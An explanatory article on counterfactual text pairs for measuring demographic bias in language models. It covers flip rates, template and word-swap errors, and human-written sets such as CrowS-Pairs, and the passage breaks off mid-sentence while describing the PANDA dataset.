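# Counterfactual text for bias testing: templates, human edits and model rewrites compared

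## How paired texts are used to test for bias

Counterfactual text testing checks whether a language model treats people differently because of a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race, religion or age. The tester takes a text that mentions a person and makes a second version in which that person belongs to another group. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair. The tester gives both to the same model with the same instructions and compares the outputs. If the texts differ in nothing else, and the model is not answering at random, any difference between the outputs comes from the attribute. Most of the difficulty is in meeting these two conditions.

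The design is older than language models. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to correspondence audits of employers, the best known of them by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004. Researchers in these audits answer real job advertisements with fictitious, matched applications, some under distinctively White-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones, and compare how often employers call back. The applications can be matched much more closely when testing a model that keeps no memory between requests, because it processes each version separately, whereas an employer would notice receiving the same application twice.

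Testers apply the comparison to several kinds of output. For classification, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, asked six models whether 8,243 public statements were true or false, and varied only the speaker's job title, for example from "Congressman" to "Congresswoman". For chat answers, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, asked four models whether the narrator was to blame in 11,270 accounts of personal quarrels from a Reddit forum. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) repeats the employer audit with models in place of employers, using 24,024 Black–White pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real job postings. In medicine, Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency-department cases and asked how urgently each patient needed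 care. Free prose is harder to compare because the tester must first decide what to look for. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, cite recommendation letters in which ChatGPT called a fictitious Kelly "warm and amiable" and a fictitious Joseph a "natural leader and role model".

### Flip rate and mean score difference

Suppose a model reads notes on six emergency patients. Each note has two versions, one about a man and one about a woman, and the model gives each version an urgency score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as "urgent". The figures are invented.

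| Pair | Score, man | Score, woman | Difference | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | −0.08 | no |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 | yes |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | +0.06 | yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | no |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.45 | −0.16 | yes |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.01 | no |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes. Write xᵢ and x′ᵢ for the two texts of pair i, ŷ for the answer and N for the number of pairs. Then

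flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) ≠ ŷ(x′ᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. Here three pairs of six flip, so the rate is 50%. The mean score difference uses the scores f themselves:

mean score difference = (1/N) Σ (f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)).

The six differences add up to −0.30, so the woman's note scores 0.05 lower on average. Some testers drop the signs before averaging, which gives 0.42/6 = 0.07. This figure is larger because pair 3 no longer cancels out part of the other differences.

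The two measures can disagree about a single pair. The score for pair 1 changes by 0.08 without flipping the verdict, while the score for pair 3 changes by 0.06 and flips it, because the pair's two scores fall on either side of the threshold. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, preferred score changes when they tested a classifier of toxic comments. They reasoned that each website sets its own threshold, and that a change far from any threshold can still reveal a bad association before it affects users. When a chat model returns only a verdict, the tester usually has to rely on flips.

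A flip rate doesn't show whether the changes mostly go against one group. In the invented set, two flips take the label "urgent" away from the woman and one gives it to her, a net loss of one pair in six. In the triage test by Young and Matthews, Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer on 43.8% of pairs, but the changes were almost balanced, with 92 flips that rated the woman less urgent for every 100 that rated the man less urgent. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on only 12.0% of pairs, but the ratio was 215 to 100 against women. Ranking the two models by flip rate would single out Nemotron for its erratic answers and hide DeepSeek's slant against women. Chalehchaleh and colleagues call these two faults instability and directionality. In the Reddit quarrels, Qwen-32B changed its verdict on 19.1% of comparisons and GPT-5 mini on 10.7%, but after cancelling opposite flips, Sharma and colleagues found nearly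 the same net advantage for women, 5.2% and 4.8% of comparisons.

Flip rates also vary considerably between tests. The statements in *Unequal Verdicts* produced flips on 6.5% to 23.6% of male–female pairs, depending on the model, whereas *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports an average of 2.2% for demographic changes across 11 models and ten decision areas. Even a high rate should be compared with the rate for simple rewording, because models change their answers then too. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that paraphrases changed answers about as often as gender swaps did.

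### When the two answers should match

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the comparison into a formal requirement. Their starting point was a toxicity classifier, a model that flags rude or disrespectful comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Let Φ(x) be the set of counterfactual versions of a text x, here all the texts that result from exchanging one identity word for another. The classifier f meets the requirement if

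|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. This is an invariance condition: the output must stay put, within ε, while the identity word changes. It applies to every pair, so one bad pair is enough to break it. With ε = 0.10 the invented triage model fails on pair 5 alone, although its average absolute difference is only 0.07. For actual measurement Garg and colleagues fall back on the average, and their ordinary classifier showed a gap of 0.140 on short, non-toxic comments.

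They call this condition counterfactual fairness. The same term also refers to a stricter causal definition, which concerns what would have happened to a person had they belonged to another group. They point out that their own edits change only the words in a text, not anyone's identity. A classifier can also meet the condition without being accurate, for example by scoring every text 0.3.

Some pairs should get different scores. Garg and colleagues call them asymmetric counterfactuals and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Internet users commonly use the first as an insult but not the second, so a classifier that scores both equally must either let the insult through or flag a harmless phrase. In theory such pairs are left out of Φ(x), but someone has to recognise them first. Garg and colleagues instead used a rough rule, concentrating on comments that human raters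 had judged non-toxic. They reasoned that a comment that is harmless about one group is usually harmless about most others, while a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it attacks. The rule misses some cases, and they give the example of a harmless mention of "black power" that becomes "white power". Fryer and colleagues also used only non-toxic originals, because they had seen many comments whose only toxic element was a slur.

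In medicine, some cases are asymmetric because of anatomy. Young and Matthews left 22 cases unpaired because the complaint concerned, for example, pregnancy or the prostate. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, removed every case containing a word from a list of sex-specific terms before they swapped genders. They then showed the altered cases to physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. Where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, there was little reason for a model's recommendation to change. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. These averages mix gender edits with changes of tone, so they do not measure gender bias alone. An unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two cases are medically equivalent, but it is better evidence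 of symmetry than a word filter.

A tester who overlooks asymmetries between groups will reward models for ignoring real differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. One of their examples of a real difference is the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. Each of their eight benchmarks therefore contains 1,000 questions on which the model should distinguish between groups and 1,000 on which it should not.

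### Pairs for testing and pairs for training

Developers also use counterfactual pairs to train models, but a pair that works for one purpose may not work for the other. Garg and colleagues tried two forms of training. In counterfactual augmentation, the developer adds the second text to the training data with the label of the first. In counterfactual logit pairing, training penalises the model for differences between its raw scores on the two texts. A strong penalty cut the gap from 0.140 to 0.002 for identity words that appeared in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for words held out of training. A test that used only the training words would have missed the gap that remained for the others.

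A faulty pair also does more harm in training than in testing, because it teaches the model the wrong answer. In a test it distorts one average, and a person who looks through the flips can find and remove it. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that their original classifier had caught and the retrained one missed, and judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual. In those cases, the model had learned to disregard the word that made the comment an attack. Fryer and colleagues therefore suggest requiring closer similarity between paired texts when the pairs are meant to correct a model, and accept looser and more varied pairs for probing it. Wang and colleagues intend their questions for evaluation only.

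### One note and three ways to rewrite it

The second text can come from a template or word list, from a person, or from another language model. An invented triage note shows what each does:

"Mr Ellis, 54, has had chest pain since his shift ended; his wife drove him in."

The tester wants a version of the note in which the patient is a woman. With a template, she replaces the note with a sentence containing a blank, such as "A 54-year-old ___ has had chest pain since the end of a shift", and fills the blank with "man" and "woman". The two texts differ only in that word, but they leave out Ellis, the wife and the drive to hospital. A word-list swap keeps the note and replaces group words by fixed rules. "Mr" becomes "Ms", "his" and "him" become "her", and "wife" becomes "husband" if the list includes that pair.

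For a human edit, someone reads the note and changes only what the new attribute requires. The result may match the list's output word for word, but a person has decided whether to change "wife" to "husband". For a model rewrite, the tester tells a language model to make the patient a woman and change nothing else. It might return, "Ms Ellis, 54, has had chest pain since finishing her shift; her husband brought her in." That reads well, but "finishing" and "brought" are off-target changes, which are differences between the texts other than the intended change of attribute.

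Even a careful editor can't change only the patient's gender in this note, because it mentions a wife. If Ms Ellis has a wife, the edit also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one. If she has a husband, the driver's gender changes too. The editor could write "spouse" in both versions, but that alters the original, and the model may still infer the spouse's gender.

Published instructions include rules for changing a partner's gender. Gourabathina and colleagues used a prompt that swaps "wife" and "husband" along with the pronouns. Sharma and colleagues told their rewriting model to change a partner's gender whenever the narrator's changed, except in quarrels between the two. For those, they wanted all four combinations of genders, so the same couple is same-sex in two versions and different-sex in the other two.

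They then checked whether romantic quarrels had produced this result by repeating the analysis on 6,855 posts about people who were not romantic partners. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds that Llama-70B blamed the narrator by 8.1 in the full set and by about 4.2 without the couples. Romantic quarrels had enlarged the effect, but much of it remained, and it was still statistically significant in all four models.

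The four-way design would also help with Mr Ellis. The tester writes the note for a man with a wife, a man with a husband, a woman with a wife and a woman with a husband, then compares the average for the two men with the average for the two women. In each group, half the couples are same-sex and half the drivers are men, so neither the type of couple nor the driver's sex can account for a difference between the averages. The design needs twice as many texts, which someone still has to write.

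## Templates and word-list swaps

A short program can write such extra versions at almost no cost by filling a template or swapping words from a list. The tester sets the rules beforehand and so knows exactly which words will differ within a pair. The typical errors also come from these rules, because the program applies each one whether or not it makes sense in the sentence.

### Filling a template

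The tester first writes a sentence with blanks, such as "The situation makes ___ feel ___", and then a list of words for each blank. The first list holds matched terms for people, such as "him" and "her" or "my son" and "my daughter", and the second holds emotion words. A program fills in every combination, so ten matched pairs and 20 emotion words give 200 counterfactual pairs.

Some templates need another blank for a word that must agree with the person. In "___ found ___ in a difficult situation", for example, "my son" requires "himself". The tester only has to handle this agreement once, when she writes the template. She then runs the tested model on all the sentences and calculates the mean score difference, often separately for each template.

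### Swapping words in an existing text

A swap starts from a list of word pairs. Lu and colleagues used 124 pairs in 2018, including "man" and "woman", according to *It's All in the Name* (2019). The choice of pairs affects the result. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "poet" with "poetess". Because the program replaces a listed word wherever it occurs, "She is the manager" becomes "He is the manageress". Even when the swap gets the gender right, the woman's version contains a rare and dated word, and a model's output may change because of that word instead of the gender. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, cite research in which different word lists led to different conclusions about bias.

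Racial terms don't come in natural pairs. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) takes nine such terms from two datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, and replaces each with any of the others. One is "amer-indian-eskimo", a database code that hardly anyone would write in a sentence. For nationality, the replacements for "British" include "Canadians", which would turn "a British nurse" into "a Canadians nurse".

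A word-swap program should make all its replacements in a single pass. If it works through the list one entry at a time, it can turn "he" into "she" and then back into "he". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current program that works in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". The program leaves quotations, web addresses and fixed phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged.

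The English word "her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him". To choose between them, *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) uses a tagger, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word. Demir and colleagues instead use a program that looks at the neighbouring words, changing "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" everywhere else.

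They also designed the rules so that a second swap restores the original text, which gives testers an easy check. A list that always turns "her" into "his" fails this check on the Ellis note, where "drove him in" becomes "drove her in" and then "drove his in". The check misses errors that the second swap undoes, such as "He is the manageress".

Some repairs meant for training data would ruin a test. Lu and colleagues' improved program leaves a gender word unchanged if it refers to a named person, so that a text about Elizabeth doesn't call her a king. In the triage note, that rule would leave Mr Ellis's pronouns unchanged, but those are the words the tester wants to change.

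In languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, a gender swap also has to change the words that agree with the noun. In Spanish, "paciente cansado" (a tired male patient) becomes "paciente cansada", although the noun stays the same. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) therefore uses the sentence's grammatical structure to identify which other words need new endings.

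### The Ellis note after a swap

A gender swap correctly turns the original Ellis note into "Ms Ellis, 54, has had chest pain since her shift ended; her husband drove her in." Swapping it back is harder, because "her" has to become "his" twice and "him" once. A list with a single entry for "her" will produce either "drove his in" or "since him shift ended".

Suppose the original note continues: "She says he had black stools last week and that his brother Mark had a heart attack at 50." Plain lists for gender and race would make these errors:

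| Words in the note | After the swap | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "drove her in" (woman's version) | "drove his in" | One entry covers both uses of "her" |
| "black stools" | "white stools" | The race list includes a colour word |
| "his brother Mark" | "her sister Mark" | The gender list has relatives but no first names |
| "She says he had" | "He says she had" | The program doesn't know who each pronoun refers to |

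The colour error changes the medical facts. Black stools can point to internal bleeding and white ones to a blocked bile duct, so a good model should respond differently to each. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) gives more harmless examples, such as a white shirt that becomes "an Asian shirt", but draws the same conclusion. When the output changes after such a swap, the tester can't tell whether the model was unfair or responded to a new meaning. A list of protected phrases helps only with phrases that someone thought to include. Demir and colleagues protect "white wine", but a medical tester would have to add "black stools".

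The last two rows of the table involve people other than the patient. The swap gives the patient a sister with heart disease instead of a brother, which changes the family history. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their program swaps every listed term in a text, including those for people other than the main subject. They also acknowledge that it doesn't change names or indirect cues, so if the note mentioned a beard, the swapped version would still give Ms Ellis one.

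For the one-line note, a tester can still produce all four combinations of patient and spouse by switching list entries on and off. Turning off the "wife"–"husband" entry produces a Ms Ellis whose wife drove her in, and leaving only that entry on produces a Mr Ellis whose husband drove him in. The method fails on the longer note, where "she" refers to the wife. To change the patient's pronouns but keep the wife's, the program would have to identify which person each pronoun refers to.

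How common such errors are depends on the texts. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a hand check of 500 sentences from a dictionary-based gender swap, which found 22 (4.4%) incorrect. Most of the errors were mismatches between a name and a pronoun, such as a baseball report in which Onelki Garcia became "she". That rate is low enough for training data, the intended use. It could matter a good deal in a test, because the flip rate itself may be only about 2%, the average in *When Names Change Verdicts*.

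Some faulty pairs are grammatical. *Counter-GAP* (2023) also counts a swapped text as invalid if the swap changes the correct answer to the test question or makes the text contradict common knowledge, for instance by giving a historical figure the opposite gender.

### Why some testers prefer fixed rules

With fixed rules, the tester can list every changed word before she runs the test. Two papers from 2026 chose them for that reason.

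In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 records from each of three datasets, on income, reoffending and credit-card default. They used a Python template to turn each record into a short profile, beginning for example "This person is a 38-year-old Male". They then changed either sex or race and ran the template again, so the two profiles differed only in the attribute word and the pronouns that depend on it. Both profiles in a race pair used the pronoun "they", so only "White" and "Non-White" differed.

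They needed this precision to test whether reasoning before answering makes a model fairer. They gave three models the same pairs, with and without the reasoning step, and had the models always choose the most likely next word. This meant that neither a stray change of phrasing nor random sampling could cause a flip. Over 41,404 usable pairs, reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508 new ones, raising the flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%. A flip shows that the attribute words changed the answer, but a harmless rewording might have changed it too.

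Demir and colleagues use their swap program during training. They want a model to give equally good answers whichever group a prompt mentions, and they judge quality with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The program rewrites each sampled answer as if it were for someone from the other group, so that the reward model can score the answers to both versions of a prompt on equal terms. They expected a language model to handle names and complicated sentences better than the program, but decided against one because calling it for every answer would be expensive and it might introduce demographic changes of its own. They did use a language model, Kimi K2.5, to build the prompt pairs, since this had to be done only once, and had a second model review the result.

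They also used the program to test the reward model. They selected answers that contained no listed word, so the swap left them unchanged, and had the model score each one under both versions of its prompt. The same answer scored higher under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 73.8%.

Looser methods can introduce unintended differences that are hard to notice. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an existing set of decision prompts whose wording varied with race and gender. In a military recruiting scenario, the version about a 20-year-old Black woman said she had great potential "while young", but the version about her white counterpart included no such reservation. The set also contained 1,386 spelling errors, which were more common for some groups than others. A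 model that rated the groups differently might have been reacting to these differences rather than to race or gender. The paper used templates instead.

### What happens when the template changes

Exact control within a pair doesn't settle which template to use. Write dₜ for the average score difference between the groups on template t. It has two parts:

dₜ = d + cₜ,

where d is the average difference over all the templates the tester might have used, and cₜ is the amount by which this wording enlarges or shrinks it. Anything the wording does equally to both groups cancels out, because both texts share it, but cₜ remains. A tester with one template cannot separate it from d.

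Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how large this part can be. They took published templates for four tasks and reworded them by hand, changing the tense or punctuation, switching between active and passive, replacing words with synonyms or adding words that left the main content intact. The rewordings only had to be similar in meaning to the originals, not exact paraphrases. A small group of specialists reviewed them and voted on which to keep. The researchers tested RoBERTa base, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters, which they trained further for three of the tasks.

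Seshadri and colleagues made 40 rewordings of seven templates for sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For each rewording, they tested whether the scores for male and female sentences differed by a statistically significant amount, and in which direction. Thirteen of the 40 gave a different result from the original template. Nine lost a significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

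This instability was limited, since 28 of the 40 rewordings still gave men significantly higher scores and only one gave women higher scores. A small change in the estimate can make a result lose significance, so a new category does not always mean a substantially different bias. Rewordings of two templates, including "The situation makes ___ feel ___", never changed category.

The other three tasks showed larger changes:

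| Task and measure | Original templates | Average after rewording | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: gap in probability of "neutral", women minus men | −0.037 | 0.007 | −81% |
| Inference: gap in share of "neutral" answers, women minus men | −0.114 | 0.028 | −75% |
| Toxicity: summed gaps in false alarms | 7.69 | 5.78 | −25% |
| Toxicity: summed gaps in missed toxic texts | 1.22 | 2.77 | +127% |
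| Fill-in: positive traits linked more to men | 21.74% | 52.50% | +141% |
| Fill-in: negative traits linked more to men | 21.10% | 55.27% | +162% |

In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence names an occupation and the second replaces it with a gendered word, so the correct answer is always "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't specify the person's gender. The published test built about two million examples from one template. Switching that template from active to passive moved the gap in "neutral" answers from −0.114 to 0.175, so the model now gave the right answer more often for women than for men. The result shown in the table as an 81% fall also changed sign, though it started at only 0.037.

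The toxicity measures add up the gaps between the error rate for each of many identity words and the overall rate. One of the five original templates supplied 72,000 of the roughly 75,700 sentences, so the totals mostly reflect that template. Such an imbalance can easily arise when testers generate every combination, because a template with more blanks yields many more sentences.

In the fill-in task, the model predicts a hidden word in a sentence, and the test measures the share of traits it associates more with men. The result depended heavily on the wording: changing "[person] is [trait]" to "[person] was [trait]" raised the share for positive traits from 22% to 67%, while changing "is" to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

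### Rewording tests on newer models

The exact percentages for RoBERTa base are a poor guide to current models, because it is tiny by current standards and three of the four tests used versions trained for a single task. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Seeing Is Locating* in November 2026 with two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14. They asked the models to rate the average intelligence of residents at 500 locations and compared the ratings with infant mortality, a proxy for poverty. An unbiased model's ratings would not correlate with infant mortality. GPT-6 Luna had rated almost every place about 5 out of 10, and the team wanted to check whether it had merely learned to look fair under the published wording.

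When the prompts included each place's coordinates, both models gave poorer places lower ratings under every wording tested. The correlation between GPT-6 Luna's ratings and infant mortality was −0.48 with the original template, −0.41 with a reworded introduction and −0.58 with a paraphrased question. For Jev-1.14, the correlation stayed between −0.72 and −0.76.

GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate changed the most. With coordinates, it refused 10% of the intelligence questions under the original template and 61% when the scale was reversed, with 0 as the highest rating. Reversing the scale is more than a plain rewording because it makes the question harder. The two plain rewordings lowered refusals to 4% and 0%. With place names instead of coordinates, refusals moved from 12% to 21% and 8%, and the reversed scale nearly eliminated the correlation.

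Refusals can distort a bias score even if the remaining answers stay the same. Wongso and colleagues calculate their score by multiplying the correlation, the spread of the ratings and the square of the answer rate. When the answer rate falls from 0.90 to 0.39, its square falls from 0.81 to 0.15, so the score would shrink by about four-fifths with no change in the ratings. A tester who rewords a template should therefore report refusals separately.

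Other recent tests found larger changes in the measured bias itself. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes in multiple-choice answers, the English score of GPT-4.1-mini ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. The direction of the bias never changed, but the ranking of the models sometimes did. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) varied only the format of the answer options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. Across 13 models, including GPT-5.5, these choices typically accounted for 55% to 90% of the variance, depending on the bias score. These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because the only other source of variation in each comparison was random differences between repeated runs. But the format also changed the order of the models, so a ranking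 from a single format is unreliable.

### What averaging over templates can fix

The usual remedy is to use many templates and average the results. If the tester draws k templates independently, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/k,

where σ is the standard deviation of cₜ, the part specific to each wording, and b is an error that all the templates share. Take invented values of σ = 0.06 and b = 0.03. One template then gives a typical error of about 0.067, and 25 templates give 0.032. Further templates can never bring it below 0.03.

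Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure the gain from using more than one template. They recorded how often each model endorsed 200 stereotyped statements under 401 templates, then compared small tests of 200 answers per model with the average over 360 of the templates. Using one template for all 200 statements gave results that differed from that average by 10.63 percentage points. Spreading the 200 answers at random over templates and statements reduced the difference to 1.86 points and cut the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%.

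Plain wording accounts for only part of this gain, because the 360 templates also varied the task, the tone and the role assigned to the model. In a separate comparison, Gan and colleagues found that the answer changed in 10.5% of cases when they asked a question in three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% when they sent the same request three times.

The quality of the average also depends on the set of templates. Gan and colleagues gave each type of template equal weight, and they point out that their average does not reflect how often people use a model in each way. An average can also hide opposite results. In Seshadri and colleagues' fill-in task, the rewordings linked an average of 52.5% of positive traits to men, which looks balanced, but one wording gave 6% and another gave 67%. Testers should therefore report the spread along with the average.

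Errors that all the templates share are part of b, and averaging doesn't remove them. If every template uses the same word list, "manageress" appears in all of them. If every template names the group, even when it is "White", which writers usually leave unstated, the average still includes any effect of that unusual label. It also includes any effect of the sentences all being short and artificial.

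Language models can now produce varied templates with little effort. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to write sentence templates from keywords, because other models often produced repetitive ones. If the model writes a template before the program inserts a group, it can't adapt the wording to that group, and the two texts in a pair still differ only in the inserted words. The templates may still share patterns typical of the model, which generating more of them with the same model would not remove.

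## Pairs written or edited by people

Swap programs make mistakes because they don't understand the text, so some testers hire people instead. These people may invent both sentences of a pair, as in the stereotype test CrowS-Pairs, or change one person's demographic group in an existing text, as in the dataset PANDA. People also write pairs in two dialects and edit hate-speech examples for training. Each text in an invented pair is usually a single sentence about a stereotype, while PANDA includes ordinary passages of up to 20 sentences.

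### Inventing both sentences

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) hired US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker wrote a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a historically disadvantaged group. The worker then copied the sentence and changed only the words needed to make it about an advantaged group. In one pair, "a female astrophysicist" becomes "a male astrophysicist". The task page showed a warning if the two sentences were more than 13 single-character edits apart.

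Workers earned at least $15 an hour, plus $1 for every four pairs that covered four different types of bias. In pilot runs, the researchers found they needed this bonus to get examples of all nine types, which include race, religion, age and disability. They also gave workers story openings as inspiration. Even so, the name "Jamal", from an example in the instructions, appears 17 times in the dataset.

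Five other workers judged whether each pair contained a recognisable stereotype and whether only the words for the group differed. A pair passed if at least three of six people approved it, counting its writer, so it needed approval from only two of the five checkers. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,508 passed this check and some smaller filters. In a later check of 100 of these pairs, with five workers per pair, a majority approved 80.

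The CrowS-Pairs test doesn't ask the model a question. It compares how probable the model finds the two sentences. Take "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". A program hides the shared words one at a time, and the model predicts each from the rest of the sentence. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the shared words, the score of a sentence S is

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S).

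The program never hides the names and pronouns, so a sentence doesn't score lower just because "Shaniqua" is a rarer name than "John". The final result is the share of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, which should be 50% for an unbiased model. Among models of the time, BERT scored 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%.

### An audit of the invented pairs

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined CrowS-Pairs and three other sets. They drew up a list of faults from the data, and four of them then labelled about 100 examples from each set or subset. Most of the crowd-written pairs had at least one fault:

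| Set | Writers | Pairs without a listed fault |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Crowdworkers | 3% |
| StereoSet, single sentences | Crowdworkers | 6% |
| StereoSet, sentences that follow a context | Crowdworkers | 0% |
| WinoBias, two subsets | Researchers | 38% and 22% |
| Winogender | Researchers | 58% |

Only 3% of the 100 CrowS-Pairs pairs sampled were free of faults. The sample is small, but it puts the share in the whole dataset below about 9%. Fixing basic faults, such as typos and extra wording changes, would raise the 3% only to 7%. Researchers wrote the WinoBias and Winogender pairs, which leave less room for error because the sentences in each pair differ only in a pronoun. Even so, 42% of the Winogender pairs had a fault.

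Some of the faulty pairs in CrowS-Pairs differ in more than the group, and others make no sense:

| Pair | Fault |
|---|---|
| "He is Asian and nerdy" / "She is white and outgoing" | Race, gender and personality all change |
| Asian people are "good at math" / white people are "ok at math" | The judgement changes along with the group |
| "Vince was poor" / "rich" "so he had very little money" | The second version contradicts itself |
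| "stubborn like an Italian" / "a spoiled brat" | The second version names no nationality |
| A bet on a "Scottish" / "American" horse | The sentence is about horses |

Any model that has learned what "rich" means will give a higher score to the version in which Vince is poor, and the test counts this as bias. In the first pair, any of the three changes could cause a difference in scores.

Workers also tended to use the same few groups in the second sentence, whether or not those groups were comparable to the one in the first. Blodgett and colleagues, who describe their search as incomplete, found that "white" replaced "poor" in 18 pairs, "Jew" in 12 and "mentally ill" in seven. In one pair, Christians replaced Mexicans. A white person can be poor, Jewish or mentally ill, so these pairs don't contrast two groups on the same attribute.

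Workers approved 80% of the pairs but only 3% passed the audit, largely because the standards differed. Workers looked for a familiar stereotype and a small edit. Blodgett and colleagues also objected to pairs that convey race through names such as Julius and Tom, and to pairs that name a group writers normally leave unstated, as in "the straight man". Many tests that researchers still use would fail on those points. A pair that failed the audit may therefore still be useful, though contradictions like the one about Vince are faults by any standard.

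Nangia and colleagues had themselves found 23 pairs like "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", which they call invalid. The developers now warn on the *CrowS-Pairs* code page that the data may not be a good indicator of bias in language models.

### Repairs and newer sets

Careful editing can remove many of these faults. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) had an expert revise the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, without knowing which set each pair came from, so that the sentences in each pair differed only in the gender word. For example, "Her mother was very nurturing" and "Her mother was very masculine" differ in the trait, so the expert made two pairs from them, each comparing a mother with a father on one trait. The expert also deleted pairs that could not be fixed simply, which left 187 of 210 in CrowS-Pairs and 223 of 252 in StereoSet.

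Both sets are meant to measure stereotyping, so they should rank models similarly. Before the repairs, the correlation between their scores was only 0.325 across a group of older models and versions trained to be less biased. It rose to 0.447 after the repairs, and to 0.667 once Zakizadeh and Pilehvar had also balanced the kinds of stereotype, such as personality traits and behaviour. With a second scoring method, the repairs alone raised it from 0.289 to 0.346, which was not statistically significant. So much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of stereotypes, which repairing individual sentences can't fix.

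Even a clean pair can mislead a test that compares probabilities. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, tried "good at math" on Llama-3.1-8B. Its average log-probability was −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls", so the model seemed to associate girls with being good at maths. But "bad at math" gave −3.26 for boys and −2.78 for girls, so it seemed to associate girls with being bad at maths too. The likely reason is that both phrases were simply more probable after "Girls". Subtracting one gap from the other cancels this general preference:

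(−3.15 + 2.82) − (−3.26 + 2.78) = −0.33 + 0.48 = +0.15.

The remaining +0.15 is a slight association of boys with being good at maths, the reverse of the first result. Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions for 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested, across nine model configurations and four languages. Existing sets lacked the opposite statements, so the team used two language models to write them. Native speakers accepted 93.8–97.5% of the statements they checked.

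Recent sets for other languages and cultures also combine human and machine work. Google Translate produced a first version of *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025), and two native speakers reviewed it, replacing American terms and names with Dutch ones. They found faults carried over from the English pairs. For *IndiCASA* (2025), a set about Indian society, language models wrote sentences and language experts screened them. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) relies more on people. It presents over 2,400 pairs about Nepali society, built with expert annotation from prejudices documented in earlier research. *Insights from a Disaggregated Analysis of Kinds of Biases* (Ivetta, Maina and Benotti, 2025) uses a set of culturally adapted pairs in nine languages. Local writers and reviewers can supply stereotypes that American workers wouldn't know. But these sets still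 consist of sentences about stereotypes, so they are of little use for testing how a model handles an ordinary medical note or job application.

### Editing existing text

PANDA, the dataset introduced in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, is closer to that purpose. Its texts come from books, film reviews, Wikipedia and collections of questions and inferences. A program first picked out passages likely to mention a person's gender, race or age, using a list of 785 terms and a tool that recognises names. Crowdworkers then processed each passage in three stages, with a different worker at each:

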